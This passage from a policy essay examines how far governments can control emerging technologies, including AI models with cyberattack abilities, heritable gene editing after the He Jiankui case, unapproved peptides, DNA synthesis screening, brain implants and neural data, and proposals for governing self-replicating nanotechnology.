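If VandeHei's account is right, the government could act quickly because only about three companies had the ability. VandeHei reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models, and compares this to "a secret regulatory regime". This pressure can change what companies build, but outsiders cannot tell what legal force it has, if any, or whether officials apply it fairly. Such pressure would also be useless against an open-weight model with the same ability.

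A pause would only gain time for defence. The government wants organisations to switch quickly to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers and does not have the newly found weaknesses. Anthropic and OpenAI have brought their switch forward by several years, to the first half of 2027, with critical systems finishing earlier. Most organisations will probably take longer. If an open-weight model reached the same ability within five months, as Zhipu's reportedly did with cyberattacks, even these two companies might not have finished switching.

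## Biotechnology and brain-computer interfaces: suppliers, clinics and users

Anyone who has downloaded an open-weight AI model can run it without help, but making an edited baby requires a fertility clinic, and fitting a brain implant requires a factory and an operating theatre. Someone who wants to inject an unapproved drug may only need to order it online. Governments can control a technique more easily when its users depend on more people, but only if some of those people report what they see or refuse to help.

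### The He Jiankui case

In June 2016 the biophysicist He Jiankui began secretly assembling a team in Shenzhen to make gene-edited babies, which Chinese rules already banned. The team planned to disable CCR5, a gene that helps HIV enter cells, in the children of fathers with the virus. According to official findings quoted in *Making sense of it all*, the team recruited eight couples by forging ethics papers. People with HIV could not legally have fertility treatment, so the team had healthy people take the blood tests in their place.

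During IVF the team injected the eggs with CRISPR, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen point. It then implanted edited embryos in two women, according to *Human genome editing*. One had twin girls, known as Lulu and Nana, in autumn 2018, and the other had a third edited baby the next year. *Getting serious about the challenge of regulating germline gene therapy* notes that doctors could already prevent fathers from passing on HIV without gene editing.

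The editing also failed to give either girl the natural mutation known to protect against HIV. *Gene-edited babies* reports that both of Nana's copies of the gene had changed but Lulu still had one normal copy, and it warns that the data are too incomplete for firm conclusions.

On 25 November 2018 MIT Technology Review reported that it had found He Jiankui's trial in a Chinese registry, and He announced the birth in a YouTube video. No inspector had discovered the experiment, although many people already knew at least part of the story, including the couples, the embryologists and the people who took the blood tests. The Associated Press later found that the American Nobel laureate Craig Mello had learned of the pregnancy in April 2018. Mello objected in an email but did not make the pregnancy public. A scientist who did not want to be famous might have kept the experiment secret much longer.

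In December 2019, a Shenzhen court convicted He Jiankui of practising medicine without a licence and imprisoned him. Zou, Li and Tao (2025) explain in *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China* that the ban on implanting edited embryos was in 2003 guidelines that carried no specific charge or sentence. One colleague received two years in prison and another a suspended 18-month sentence, according to *Legal reflections on the case of genome-edited babies*.

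China then filled the gap with a criminal law that took effect in March 2021. Anyone who implants an edited human embryo faces up to three years in prison in "serious" cases and three to seven years in "particularly serious" ones. *Governance of Heritable Human Gene Editing World-Wide and Beyond* points out that the law does not define "serious".

The Chinese State Council's *Regulation on the Administration of Clinical Research on and Clinical Translational Application* (2025) took effect on 1 May 2026. It allows only top-ranked hospitals to run clinical research on new biomedical techniques, and they must report each project to the health ministry within five working days of its ethics approval. A hospital that tries a prohibited technique faces a fine of 1 million to 10 million yuan, or 10 to 20 times its illegal earnings if these reach 1 million yuan. The people responsible lose the right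 to do such research for at least ten years and possibly for life.

A team that forges ethics approvals will not report its project to the ministry, so the regulation may do more good by promising rewards to informants. Several people could have exposed He Jiankui. The regulation also bans researchers from charging their subjects, which removes one motive for secret trials. In April 2026 the health ministry published draft rules to close loopholes that had let some institutions profit from experimental treatments, according to Caixin's *China Moves to Tighten Oversight of Cutting-Edge Biomedical Therapies* (2026).

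### Companies that want to edit embryos

Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026) describes three American startups that openly hope to edit embryos: Preventive, Bootstrap Bio and Manhattan Genomics. Manhattan closed in March 2026 after its founders fell out. One of them, Cathy Tie, who was once married to He Jiankui, then launched Origin Genomics. The company says it will work only in the United States and under independent ethics review.

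The clause that stops the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) from considering mitochondrial donation also covers any trial that involves edited embryos. Starting such a trial without the FDA is illegal, so Congress has closed the normal legal route. Congress has included the clause, which is roughly 100 words long, in the yearly spending laws for about a decade. If Congress left it out one year, the ban would lapse, but the companies would still have to convince the FDA that the method was safe.

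Checking an edited embryo for harmful mistakes would be difficult, partly because CRISPR often changes only some of an embryo's cells, and a clinic can safely remove only a few for testing. If a fifth of the cells contain a harmful mistake and the clinic tests five at random, the chance that it misses the mistake is 0.8^5, or 33%. If only a tenth of the cells contain it, the chance is 59%. Newer tools make fewer mistakes. Tangermann (2026), in *Scientists Concerned Latest Gene Editing of Human Embryos Could "Open the Floodgates"*, reports on work that edited human embryos at the single-cell stage.

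Experts disagree widely about how long this will take. Paula Amato, a fertility specialist who now advises Preventive, told Undark in 2025 that the technology was three to five years from being ready for patients. Three professional societies for gene and cell therapy estimated that it would take "much more than a decade" just to understand the risks.

Few couples need embryo editing to avoid passing on a disease, because most couples at risk can have several embryos tested and implant a healthy one. Editing would help mainly when every embryo is bound to inherit the disease. A 2019 analysis of 19 single-gene disorders found that this probably applies to fewer than a dozen American births a year, which could hardly sustain a company. Max Berry, co-founder of a biotechnology company, concluded on a slide at a 2025 meeting in Berkeley that "Germline Genetic Modification is Only for Enhancement".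 But experts doubt that editing could do much to enhance traits such as intelligence, which depend on a great many genes.

Some companies have looked for ways around American law. The Wall Street Journal reported that Preventive was considering experiments in the United Arab Emirates, and Berry suggested that a well-funded team could implant edited embryos abroad within 12 to 24 months. Tie hopes to use state "Right to Try" laws, which give patients access to unapproved treatments, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *Serial Entrepreneur and “Frankenstein’s” Ex Launches (Another) New Germline Editing Startup* (2026). Most of these laws cover only drugs that have passed a first safety trial, and Congress currently blocks such trials for embryo editing. It is also unclear whether an embryo counts as a patient.

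The Broad Institute, a research centre in Massachusetts that holds important CRISPR patents, also forbids its licensees to use the technology for heritable changes. This private governance relies on courts to enforce the patents, the earliest of which expire in the 2030s.

The title of Kleeman (2026), *‘There is no way to stop this’*, comes from Tie's view of embryo editing. Tie is probably right if this means that some clinic somewhere will eventually edit embryos again. The parents could then bring the child home, and no government could undo the change. But a ban can succeed without stopping every case. A hundred edited children would have little effect on a world with about 130 million births a year. An industry serving millions of parents would have to advertise, employ embryologists and raise money, so governments could easily find it.

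### Peptides

Drugs that people inject at home, such as peptides, are much harder to control. Peptides are short chains of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins. Some are approved medicines, including the GLP-1 weight-loss drugs, but many people inject unapproved ones hoping for more energy, better sleep or faster healing.

Americans used to get many of these peptides from compounding pharmacies, which mix drugs to a doctor's prescription and are regulated mainly by state boards. In 2023 the FDA in effect stopped the pharmacies from supplying more than a dozen peptides because of possible safety risks. *An FDA Committee Just Voted in Favor of Peptides* (Semuels 2026) reports that customers turned to other sellers, including suppliers in China. Many websites label the vials "for research use only" but sell them to customers who are plainly not laboratories. The New York Times reported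 in January 2026 that American imports of hormone and peptide compounds from China had roughly doubled, to $328 million, in the first three quarters of 2025.

The FDA responded in 2025 by sending warning letters to some of the sellers. But a seller can reopen under another name, and the agency cannot realistically pursue the users, who are like the million rule-breakers in Becker's model. The products can be dangerous even if the peptide is harmless, because nobody checks the dose or whether the vial is sterile. In July 2025 two women were in critical condition after peptide injections at an anti-ageing festival in Las Vegas, although this does not prove that the peptides were at fault.

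In July 2026 an FDA advisory committee considered whether pharmacies should be able to supply seven of the peptides again. The agency's staff advised against the first two, BPC-157 and KPV. For BPC-157, they found only one trial of its effect on ulcerative colitis, a bowel disease, in which 46 patients received the peptide as an enema instead of an injection. For KPV, they found no human studies. The committee still backed BPC-157 by eight votes to six, with one abstention, and supported six of the seven peptides in all, according to RAPS's *FDA advisory committee backs two more peptides, rejects one for compounding list* (2026). ABC News' *FDA advisers narrowly vote to add 6 peptides* (2026) notes that the votes do not bind the FDA.

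Many of those who voted yes argued that patients would otherwise buy from the grey market. As Thierer would predict, people evaded a rule until the evasion became the main argument for relaxing it. Elizabeth Rebello, an anaesthetist on the committee, objected that the members were responding to "a market-induced demand" instead of good science.

The case is weaker evidence for Thierer's argument than it looks. Many of the committee's voting members worked for or advised companies that could profit from peptides, and the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., had already supported wider access. The government may have changed its mind for reasons other than defeat, as it did over encryption.

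Legal supply would restore some control, because regulators can revoke a pharmacy's licence. How much control it restored would depend on the price. Most music pirates switched to legal services when these became cheap and convenient, but if a pharmacy charged several times as much as a website, many customers would keep buying from the website.

### Clinics in permissive places

Very few people can make a gene therapy at home. In 2017 the American biohacker Josiah Zayner injected his own arm with a CRISPR mixture meant to enlarge the muscle, with no visible result. The FDA warned that selling such kits for self-treatment was illegal. People who want an unapproved gene therapy therefore usually go to a clinic, and some travel to places with looser rules.

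One such place is Próspera, a privately run zone on the Honduran island of Roatán. The company Minicircle has offered a gene therapy there for about $25,000. The therapy makes the body produce more follistatin, a protein that encourages muscle growth. The best-known customer is Bryan Johnson, a wealthy American who spends millions of dollars trying to avoid aging. Minicircle reported small muscle gains in a study of just over 40 people, but the study had no comparison group, so nobody can tell how much of the gain came from the treatment rather than exercise or chance. Undark reports that Bootstrap Bio has also considered testing gene editing on adults in Próspera.

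A study of this size also provides little evidence about safety. If a serious side effect occurs at rate r, the chance that none of 40 people suffers it is (1 − r)^40. That chance is still 5% when r is about 7%. So even if all 40 customers are well, a serious side effect could still harm about one person in fourteen.

Montana has brought the same idea into the United States. A May 2025 law lets the state license clinics to sell drugs that have completed only a phase 1 trial, the first stage of human testing. Customers need not be seriously ill. Phase 1 trials often include only 20 to 80 people and mainly look for dangerous reactions, so buyers have little evidence that the drug works. The clinics must spend 2% of their profits on access for Montana residents.

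Montana cannot override federal law, however. The FDA can still act against a company that ships an unapproved drug into the state, unless the drug is for someone with a life-threatening illness who qualifies under the federal Right to Try law. The clinics therefore depend on federal officials choosing not to interfere, much as cannabis shops do. A drug company seeking national approval may also not want to annoy the FDA by supplying the clinics.

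American stem cell clinics have harmed patients by selling treatments before testing them. In 2015 three women each paid a Florida clinic $5,000 to inject cells from their own fat into both eyes, and all three suffered severe vision loss. In 2019 the FDA won a court case against the company. Because the company had a physical address and a bank account, it could not simply reopen as another website.

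But there were far too many stem cell clinics to sue one by one. The bioethicist Leigh Turner counted 2,754 of them in the United States in 2021, nearly five times as many as in 2016. In 2025 Florida made it legal for doctors to use some unapproved stem cell treatments for pain, wounds and orthopaedic problems. Governments can control any one clinic, but they may lack the staff to control thousands. Competition for patients also gives each state or country a reason to be lenient.

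### DNA made to order

Laboratories that need a particular piece of DNA usually order it from a company that assembles it chemically. The DNA is very useful for making vaccines and studying disease. Because these orders go through companies, governments also have a chance to stop someone from obtaining parts of a dangerous virus. Bostrom wanted to strengthen this control.

To screen an order, the supplier checks who the customer is and uses software to compare the order with sequences from dangerous organisms and toxins. If something matches, an expert examines the order and may ask the customer to explain the work. The supplier can then ship the DNA, refuse the order, or report the customer to the authorities.

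Most matches come from legitimate orders, because harmless organisms share many genes with harmful ones and many scientists study diseases for good reasons. Suppose one order in a million is malicious and the software flags 1% of the legitimate ones. Experts would have to examine about 10,000 orders to find the malicious one. This work costs money and delays customers, so a supplier that skips it can charge less and deliver faster than its competitors.

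Many suppliers screen anyway. The International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group that began in 2009, requires its members to screen and estimates that they have about 80% of the world's capacity. Free screening software has reduced the cost. But voluntary screening by 80% of the industry stops fewer than 80% of attackers, because attackers can seek out suppliers that don't screen. Solving this problem requires a rule that also binds the remaining companies, and it has to cover more than one country because DNA is easy to mail.

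As of early 2026, most governments had not made screening compulsory:

| Place | Position |
|---|---|
| United States | A 2024 policy told federally funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that screen. In May 2025 President Trump ordered a replacement within 90 days, but officials missed the deadline. A bill introduced in the Senate in early 2026 would make screening compulsory. |
| United Kingdom | Guidance of October 2024 asks suppliers to screen but does not compel them. |
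| European Union | In December 2025 the European Commission proposed compulsory screening as part of a Biotech Act, which needs the approval of the European Parliament and the member states. |

Other laws already cover the most serious cases. The United States, for example, forbids people to possess certain viruses, or complete genetic material that could produce them, without registration. These laws let police act against someone who has such material, whereas screening is meant to keep anyone from getting it.

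Benchtop synthesisers make DNA synthesis harder to control because they produce DNA in the customer's own laboratory, so no outside supplier sees each order. Control then depends on the few companies that make the machines. A government could require them to check their buyers, record where each machine is, and build in screening that blocks dangerous sequences before the machine starts. As drafted, the European proposal would cover makers of these machines as well as suppliers of DNA.

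This kind of rule is far easier to introduce before thousands of machines are in use. Today's machines have limited abilities and depend on special chemicals, which regulators can also control. If a later machine could use common chemicals and accept any software, its maker would have no more control over it than a developer has over a downloaded AI model.

### Brain implants

Implants that let people control computers by thought are still very rare. A review by Patrick-Krueger and colleagues in Nature Reviews Bioengineering counted 67 people who had received one in trials by the end of 2023. Neuralink alone reported 21 participants in January 2026, and trials of China's NEO device had included more than thirty people. The worldwide total by late 2026 was probably no more than a few hundred. Simpler devices that only send signals to the brain are much more common. Well over 100,000 people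 have had deep brain stimulators, mostly for Parkinson's disease.

Users of brain implants still depend on the manufacturer and the surgical team after the operation. Technicians have to adjust the software as the brain's signals change, somebody has to repair security flaws, and a surgeon may have to replace a battery or remove an infected device. A black-market implant would be a poor purchase because nobody would do this work. Users' dependence on maintenance also lets a regulator intervene for years, by demanding reports of injuries, ordering a recall or refusing to allow a new model.

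Governments may use this power to speed the technology up. In mid-2025 seven Chinese government bodies published a plan for the brain-computer interface industry that calls for breakthroughs in the main technologies by 2027 and two or three globally influential companies by 2030. China had already begun to add brain-computer interfaces to its medical pricing system. In March 2025 the province of Hubei set a fee of 6,552 yuan, about $900, for fitting an invasive interface and 3,139 yuan for removing one. The fees do not cover the device.

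The state that approved NEO in March 2026 wants both safe implants and a successful industry. These aims are usually compatible, because an implant that injured people would damage the industry. They conflict when a regulator has to decide whether a promising device needs another two years of trials while a foreign rival is catching up.

### Headsets and brain data

Wearable devices do not require surgery. A headset that measures electrical activity through the scalp costs a few hundred dollars, and in most countries a company can sell it without medical approval as long as it makes no medical claims. Stopping people from using these headsets at home would be about as hard for a government as stopping them from using fitness watches. However, the headsets often send their data to the manufacturer.

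In 2021 Chile became the first country to address brain activity in its constitution, with an amendment saying that the law must especially protect brain activity and the information that comes from it. Guido Girardi, a senator who had promoted the amendment, later bought an Insight headset from the American company Emotiv. The company stored his brain recordings on its servers, and he could not export them without a paid licence. Girardi sued, and in August 2023 Chile's Supreme Court ordered Emotiv to delete his data and told the health and customs authorities to examine the device.

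The ruling supports Goldsmith and Wu, because a court in a medium-sized country imposed a rule on a foreign company that wanted to sell there. But it was an easy case, with one well-known plaintiff who knew which company had his data. Many other users may not know which companies have theirs. The Neurorights Foundation, an American campaign group, examined 30 companies that sell such devices and reported in 2024 that 29 of them had access to their customers' brain data without meaningful limits.

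An open-source headset that stores everything on its owner's computer would be beyond the reach of such a ruling, but no company would have the data either. For privacy, then, the lack of a control point does little harm, because the main threat is the same company that a government can regulate.

Other governments have begun to follow Chile. Colorado and California extended their privacy laws to neural data in 2024. In November 2025 the member states of UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology. Under the Recommendation, governments should protect mental privacy, be especially careful with children, and restrict the use of brain data for monitoring employees or manipulating customers. It is not binding, but legislators in different countries can copy from the same text.

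Current headsets measure rough patterns of brain activity that can indicate sleepiness or attention, often unreliably, and do not read thoughts. Legislators have therefore acted unusually early, before any large industry could lobby to keep the data. But the abilities that eventually emerge may be quite different from the ones they wrote rules for.

### A device that its user cannot remove

People who stop trusting the company that makes their headset can take it off, but someone with an implant needs another operation to have it removed, which may be dangerous. By then they may also rely on the device to speak or see.

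More than 350 blind people received the Argus II, an implant that gave them a crude form of sight. Its American maker, Second Sight, stopped producing it in 2019 and nearly went bankrupt the next year. Users still had the implants in their eyes but could no longer count on repairs or upgrades.

Rita Leggett, an Australian with severe epilepsy, had the opposite problem. An experimental implant warned her of seizures, and she came to feel that it was part of her. After the company behind the trial ran out of money, surgeons removed the device, although she wanted to keep it.

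A right to keep one's implant would have helped Leggett but not the Argus users, who needed someone to maintain theirs. A government could require manufacturers to set money aside for this, as many already require mining companies to do for site cleanup. If support cost $5,000 per person a year, supporting 350 people for twenty years would cost $35 million. A small company would find that hard to raise, so the rule would protect users but result in fewer implants.

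The technologist Rich MacKinnon has proposed a "Cyborg Bill of Rights" that deals with some of these problems. It would free people from "exploitive or injurious" outside ownership of vital body parts and gradually give them part ownership of long-term implants. It would also give them control over any software agents operating inside their bodies.

Sandberg, in *Review of the cyborg bill of rights 1.0*, is sympathetic to the bill but argues that legal rights have to be enforceable, and asks, "How do you enforce sovereignty against spyware?" A program that copies signals from an implant may leave no trace that the user can notice, and the user can hardly go to court over copying that nobody has detected.

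A partial solution is to inspect manufacturers before anyone is harmed. Since 2023, companies seeking US approval for an internet-connected medical device have had to list its software components and show how they will find and fix security flaws. A regulator could also require independent tests of what data an implant sends and to whom. These checks work because there are few manufacturers. They are less useful if a manufacturer later changes the software, so the regulator has to examine important updates too.

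They also do little about a government that wants the data for itself. Sandberg discusses an American case in which police obtained a suspected arsonist's pacemaker data. The police had followed due process, so MacKinnon's bill would have allowed it. American courts have generally refused to let police remove a bullet from a suspect's body as evidence, but copying data requires no surgery. Sandberg thinks the law may well become more invasive as bodies become easier to read. A person with an implant would then have to rely on the state's courts for protection from the state, which also enforces the manufacturer's duties.

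### From most to least governable

The table ranks these techniques by how far a government that made a serious effort could change what most users do.

| Rank | Technique | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Brain implants | Every user needs a manufacturer and a surgical team, and goes on needing support for years. |
| 2 | Heritable genome editing | It needs a fertility clinic and skilled staff, and only three edited children are publicly known. But one willing clinic is enough, and a secret birth may never come to light. |
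| 3 | Made-to-order DNA | A limited number of companies can check every order, but many governments do not require it, and benchtop machines can bypass the suppliers. |
| 4 | Experimental-treatment clinics | A clinic has an address and licences to lose, but there are thousands of them, and patients can travel. |
| 5 | Brain-reading headsets | Courts can reach the companies that store the data, but not what people do with a headset at home. |
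| 6 | Unapproved peptides | Many sellers are abroad, the parcels are small, and users inject themselves. |

The ranking doesn't account for how much harm each kind of evasion does. A million illegal peptide injections would mostly harm the people who took them, but a single DNA order could contribute to a pandemic.

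## Nanotechnology and the limiting case

Even someone who buys peptides from an anonymous website depends on a factory to make them and a postal service to deliver them. Molecular nanotechnology could end that dependence. If a machine at home could make almost anything from common materials, including copies of itself, a government would have no suppliers to license or parcels to inspect. No such machine is publicly known to exist, but people have argued since the 1980s about how to govern one. Their proposals show what a state might still do if it couldn't control supply or delivery.

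### Machines that copy themselves

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), Eric Drexler proposed artificial molecular machines called assemblers, about the size of bacteria, which would hold reactive molecules in exact positions until they bonded. Living cells already contain molecular machines, such as the ribosomes that build proteins from instructions copied from DNA, but assemblers could also work with materials that cells cannot, such as diamond. He later put more emphasis on a desktop "nanofactory". GiveWell's *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing* explains that a nanofactory would follow a data file, as a 3D printer does, and build objects from molecules of common elements such as carbon, oxygen and nitrogen.

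An assembler is also made of atoms, so it could build a copy of itself. Freitas and Merkle's *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004) describes a design with about a billion atoms and arms that each handle about a million atoms a second. Such a machine could copy itself in under 15 minutes. If every copy also copies itself, one machine becomes 2^n machines after n doublings. The table uses a doubling time of 15 minutes and a mass of about 2 × 10^−17 kilograms per machine, assuming each machine is mostly carbon.

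| Time | Machines | Total weight |
|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 1 million | 0.00000002 grams |
| 10 hours | 1.1 trillion | 0.02 grams |
| 15 hours | 1.2 × 10^18 | 23 kilograms |
| 20 hours | 1.2 × 10^24 | 24,000 tonnes |
| 26 hours | 2 × 10^31 | 400 billion tonnes |

The last figure is not far below the weight of all the carbon in living things. In 1986 Drexler warned that machines able to live on almost anything could out-compete real bacteria and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". This became known as the "grey goo" problem.

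Growth like this would stop long before it reached the last row. *E. coli* bacteria can double every 20 minutes. At that rate one cell's descendants would outweigh the Earth within two days, but they run out of food first. Freitas and Merkle's machines would float in a tank of special chemicals and stop copying themselves when the chemicals ran out. Machines loose in the open would use up whatever was near them, and then only those at the edge of the swarm could keep copying themselves.

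Heat is another limit. Suppose that building a kilogram of machines releases 100 million joules. In the last 15 minutes shown in the table, the machines would give off heat nearly 200 times as fast as the Earth absorbs sunlight, which would burn the biomass they consume and probably the machines too. Robert Freitas, a nanotechnology researcher, estimated in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy* (2000) that machines that warmed the planet by only about 4°C would need about 20 months to consume the biosphere. Faster machines would be hotter and so easier to detect.

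Drexler himself came to regard grey goo as "an obsolete distraction", as he wrote in Times Higher Education's *You have been 'grey gooed'*. He worried more that people would use nanotechnology to make powerful weapons that do not copy themselves.

### Staying ahead or giving up

The law professor Glenn Reynolds (2003) recounts in *Nanotechnology and Regulatory Policy* that Drexler at first kept quiet about his ideas because they seemed so dangerous, but changed his mind when he realised that other people would think of them too. The physicist Richard Feynman had suggested building things atom by atom decades earlier.

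In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler argued that a ban would fail because no country could be sure its rivals were obeying it. He wanted a group of cooperating democracies to develop assemblers first and use their lead to build defences. These would include "active shields", systems of tiny machines that would find and destroy dangerous replicators, much as white blood cells attack germs.

This plan would require governments to stay ahead of every rival, agree among themselves and resist using an overwhelming military advantage. The physicist Mark Gubrud doubted that rivals would wait passively for the outcome. In a paper published by the Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded to prepare for nanotechnology, Gubrud argued that relying on "peace through strength" would lead towards another world war. He thought the world would ultimately need an integrated international security system,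 though he recognised this would require unprecedented cooperation.

Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, wanted to stop some of the research altogether. In *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000) he argued that nanotechnology, genetic engineering and robotics were more dangerous than nuclear weapons in that they would not need large facilities or rare materials. "Knowledge alone will enable the use of them", he wrote. He called for the "relinquishment" of the most dangerous lines of research, and accepted that some people might die for lack of treatments the research would have produced. *Manifest Technology* quotes his complaint that scientists had begun the Pugwash conferences on nuclear arms control roughly 15 years too late.

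Joy hoped that scientists would refuse to do dangerous work, but he also wanted governments to verify that they had stopped. Inspectors would need access to ordinary laboratories and companies worldwide. Verification would be much harder if, as Joy feared, knowledge alone is enough to cause a disaster, because inspectors may have nothing to find until it is too late.

Critics mostly thought Joy was asking for something impossible. In *Promise and Peril*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2000) argued that the technologies would come anyway and that ethical guidelines and responsible oversight were the better answer. A reply in *The Invisible Future* accused Joy of "tunnel vision" for seeing the technology coming but not the many ways society might respond.

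### Reynolds's case for light regulation

Reynolds gave the most detailed argument against a ban. He was on the Foresight Institute's board when he published the first version in 2002, according to UPI's *Nano research should study consequences* (2002), so he was not a neutral judge of the field.

He pointed out that a narrow ban on assemblers would leave most of the necessary research legal, while a broad one would cover chip-making and much of biotechnology. Researchers could also easily hide the work, since they used computers and scanning microscopes that laboratories often built themselves. His main objection was that a ban would have to be perfect. If it stopped 99.999% of the research but missed a few projects run by rogue states, those states would have the technology to themselves, and nobody else would know how to defend against it.

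Reynolds also opposed keeping nanotechnology inside secret military programmes. American law treats some information about nuclear weapons as classified from the moment anyone thinks of it. He describes a small company, with no government contracts, that learned when it tried to patent an invention that its staff could not legally keep working with it unless they passed security checks.

Reynolds modeled his proposal for nanotechnology on the regulation of genetic engineering. In 1974 leading biologists called for a pause in certain risky experiments. The next year they met at Asilomar in California to write safety guidelines, which became compulsory for research funded by the National Institutes of Health in 1976. Many private companies followed them voluntarily. Reynolds wanted the state to require that laboratories be safe and that replicators be unable to survive outside them. He expected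 professional norms to provide much of the remaining oversight, because colleagues notice misconduct that an inspector would not see.

The comparison is less reassuring than Reynolds suggests. He says that the early fears about genetic engineering were mostly exaggerated, so the episode shows that light rules can work for research that turns out to be fairly safe, but it gives little reason to think they would work for research that could destroy a city. His point about the 99.999% ban also applies to his own proposal, since a rogue state that would break a ban would ignore professional norms too. His case therefore depends on law-abiding countries using their freedom to build good defences, and he gives little evidence that such defences are possible.

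### Safety built into the machine

In February 1999, Drexler and Reynolds both attended a Foresight workshop in Monterey, California, that began drafting guidelines for the field. An early version said that artificial replicators must not be able to copy themselves in a natural environment, and that companies that followed the guidelines could get cheaper insurance. In a later discussion, Joy suggested requiring developers to buy insurance, though no insurer could cover the worst accidents.

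Jacobstein's 2006 version of the *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development* describes two ways to make a replicator safer. In a "broadcast" design, the machine stores no instructions and has to receive them, encrypted, from outside. In a "vitamin" design, it needs a substance that does not occur in nature. Both create a control point, because somebody has to send the instructions or supply the substance.

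Most of the guidelines relied on researchers and companies to behave well and score their own compliance from 0 to 5. But Jacobstein expected governments to monitor military uses and hoped the guidelines would eventually become specific enough to enforce by law, perhaps with unannounced inspections. He also conceded that a skilled and determined adversary could get around most built-in controls, so he wanted an "immune system" like Drexler's shields.

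In *Safe Exponential Manufacturing* (2004), Drexler and Chris Phoenix, another nanotechnology researcher, argued that manufacturers do not need free-roaming replicators. A factory could use many simple machines, each fixed in place and designed for one job, to make small parts and join them into larger ones. A machine taken out of the factory could do nothing, and Jacobstein compares it to a light bulb pulled from its socket. The factory would also need outside power, materials and instructions, so it could not copy itself by accident.

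The factory's owner could still tell it to make the parts for another factory. If every factory made one more each week, one factory would become 8.6 billion (2^33) in 33 weeks, enough for everyone on Earth. The design prevents a runaway accident but does not stop the technology from spreading. The state would have little to do as long as everyone builds factories of this kind, which should be easier to make than grey goo. Someone would still have to deal with a person who deliberately used one to make a dangerous replicator or an ordinary weapon.

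### Progress by 2026

Atomically precise manufacturing, the usual modern name for Drexler's proposal, was still far from a working factory in late 2026. Researchers have been able to move single atoms since at least 1989, when IBM scientists used the tip of a microscope to arrange 35 xenon atoms into the company's initials. But a microscope that placed one atom a second would take about 32 years to place the billion atoms in Freitas and Merkle's machine.

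Chemists can make much larger structures by designing molecules that fit together by themselves in a liquid. *Nano-solutions for the 21st century* (Drexler and Pamlin, 2013) shows one with about half a million atoms and says it was quick and cheap to make. AI has since made it much easier to design new proteins. These methods produce useful objects, including parts for simple molecular machines, but they cannot yet produce a machine that builds whatever its owner asks for. Foresight Institute's *Defend Against Physical Threats*, written by enthusiasts, says advanced nanotechnology is "likely still many years off".

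### Unlimited power on both sides

If nanofactories arrive anyway and keep improving, users would have machines that free them from suppliers, as the Extropians usually imagined. But the police could also make sensors smaller than a grain of dust for almost nothing and put them in every building, which is what people who fear a police state usually imagine.

Assuming unlimited power doesn't settle the matter, because the state's ability to search could grow faster or more slowly than users' ability to hide. Let T measure how good the technology is, starting at 1. If users' ability to hide grows in proportion to T, the state's ability to search might grow as T² or only as the square root of T.

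| Technology (T) | Users' ability to hide | State's ability to search, if it grows as T² | State's ability to search, if it grows as √T |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 100,000,000 | 100 |

All these abilities grow without limit as T increases. But when T is 10,000, the state is either 10,000 times better at searching than users are at hiding or 100 times worse, depending on which of the last two columns is right. If a technology is arbitrarily powerful, we are far down the table, but we still don't know which column applies. Anyone who predicts that the state will keep or lose control has to explain why searching or hiding would improve faster.

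The difficulty of detection is part of the explanation. Uncontrolled replicators would give off heat, and nuclear tests shake the ground, so both are relatively easy to detect. But a home nanofactory making a poison may look just like one making a medicine. The Foresight Institute points out that almost nobody has a private reason to handle uranium, whereas nearly everyone would have private reasons to use a general-purpose factory. A monitor might have to track individual molecules inside people's homes to tell harmful uses from harmless ones.

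As with law online, the state's success also depends on how much compliance a rule needs. Suppose a billion people own nanofactories, and each year one in a million of them tries to make something that would kill millions of people. To keep the yearly chance that any of them succeeds below 1%, the state would need about a 99.999% chance of stopping each of the 1,000 attempts. Reynolds thought a ban could not be that reliable, but a defence against these attacks would need to be equally reliable.

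It also matters who gets the technology first, especially if it can copy itself. If both sides' machines double in number every 15 minutes, a side with a ten-hour head start would have about a trillion times as many. Real factories would be slower and would run short of energy and materials, so the advantage would be smaller. Still, a government that put defences everywhere before the public had nanofactories might be able to keep evasion difficult indefinitely, but if the designs leaked first, it might never catch up.

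The first designers of a nanofactory will probably have very good AI. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* expects rapid automated growth to start later and be slower in physical production than in AI, partly because mental work is easier to automate. The few companies with the best AI would then be well placed to design a nanofactory first, and governments have authority over those companies. Engineers could also simulate nanotechnology well before anyone could build it, which would give them time to design defences. But the Foresight Institute warns that rivals might attack a country that seemed about to deploy such defences, and admits that it has "no simple answer to this problem".

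### Locks on a machine that can build anything

A government that developed nanofactories first could also require restrictions in every one. Many colour photocopiers already cannot copy banknotes, because a few manufacturers agreed to build in software that recognises them. Foresight Institute's *Safety, Accidents and Abuse*, a chapter of a 1991 book that Drexler co-wrote, proposes something similar. Regulators would inspect experimental devices, and factories that could make only approved products would then sell those products cheaply to everyone. Few people would have a reason to break the rules, because popular goods would be easy to get legally. Legal music services reduced piracy in the same way.

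Drexler had also suggested sealed laboratories, small enough to hold, in which anyone could experiment with assemblers. Information could leave the laboratory, but trying to open it would destroy the contents. People could then do research freely without being able to remove a replicator.

These locks would have to withstand millions of people trying to break them, some with very powerful AI. Someone who disables the software on a photocopier has only one unlocked machine, but someone who unlocked a general-purpose nanofactory could use it to make more unlocked factories. If each factory made one copy a week, there could be a billion of them in 30 weeks. The first successful break might therefore end control, as the release of an AI model's weights does. The state would have a few weeks to find the copies, or would need defences that worked after the locks had failed.

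The Foresight Institute hopes to provide such defences without giving one government control of them. It proposes "multipolar active shields", run by many parties that would watch one another as well as everyone else. The sensors would encrypt what they recorded and reveal it only if they detected a type of threat that the parties had specified in advance. A bomb-sniffing dog is similar in that it reacts to explosives but reveals nothing else about a bag. If one part of the shield attacked people illegitimately, the other parts would combine to stop it.

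The chapter acknowledges "the great fear" that such a shield could become a permanent military takeover. Even if it worked as planned, it would forbid certain uses of technology wherever it operated and stop them by force. This would make it much like a state by Weber's definition, although it might leave today's governments with little to do.

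## Private substitutes for regulation

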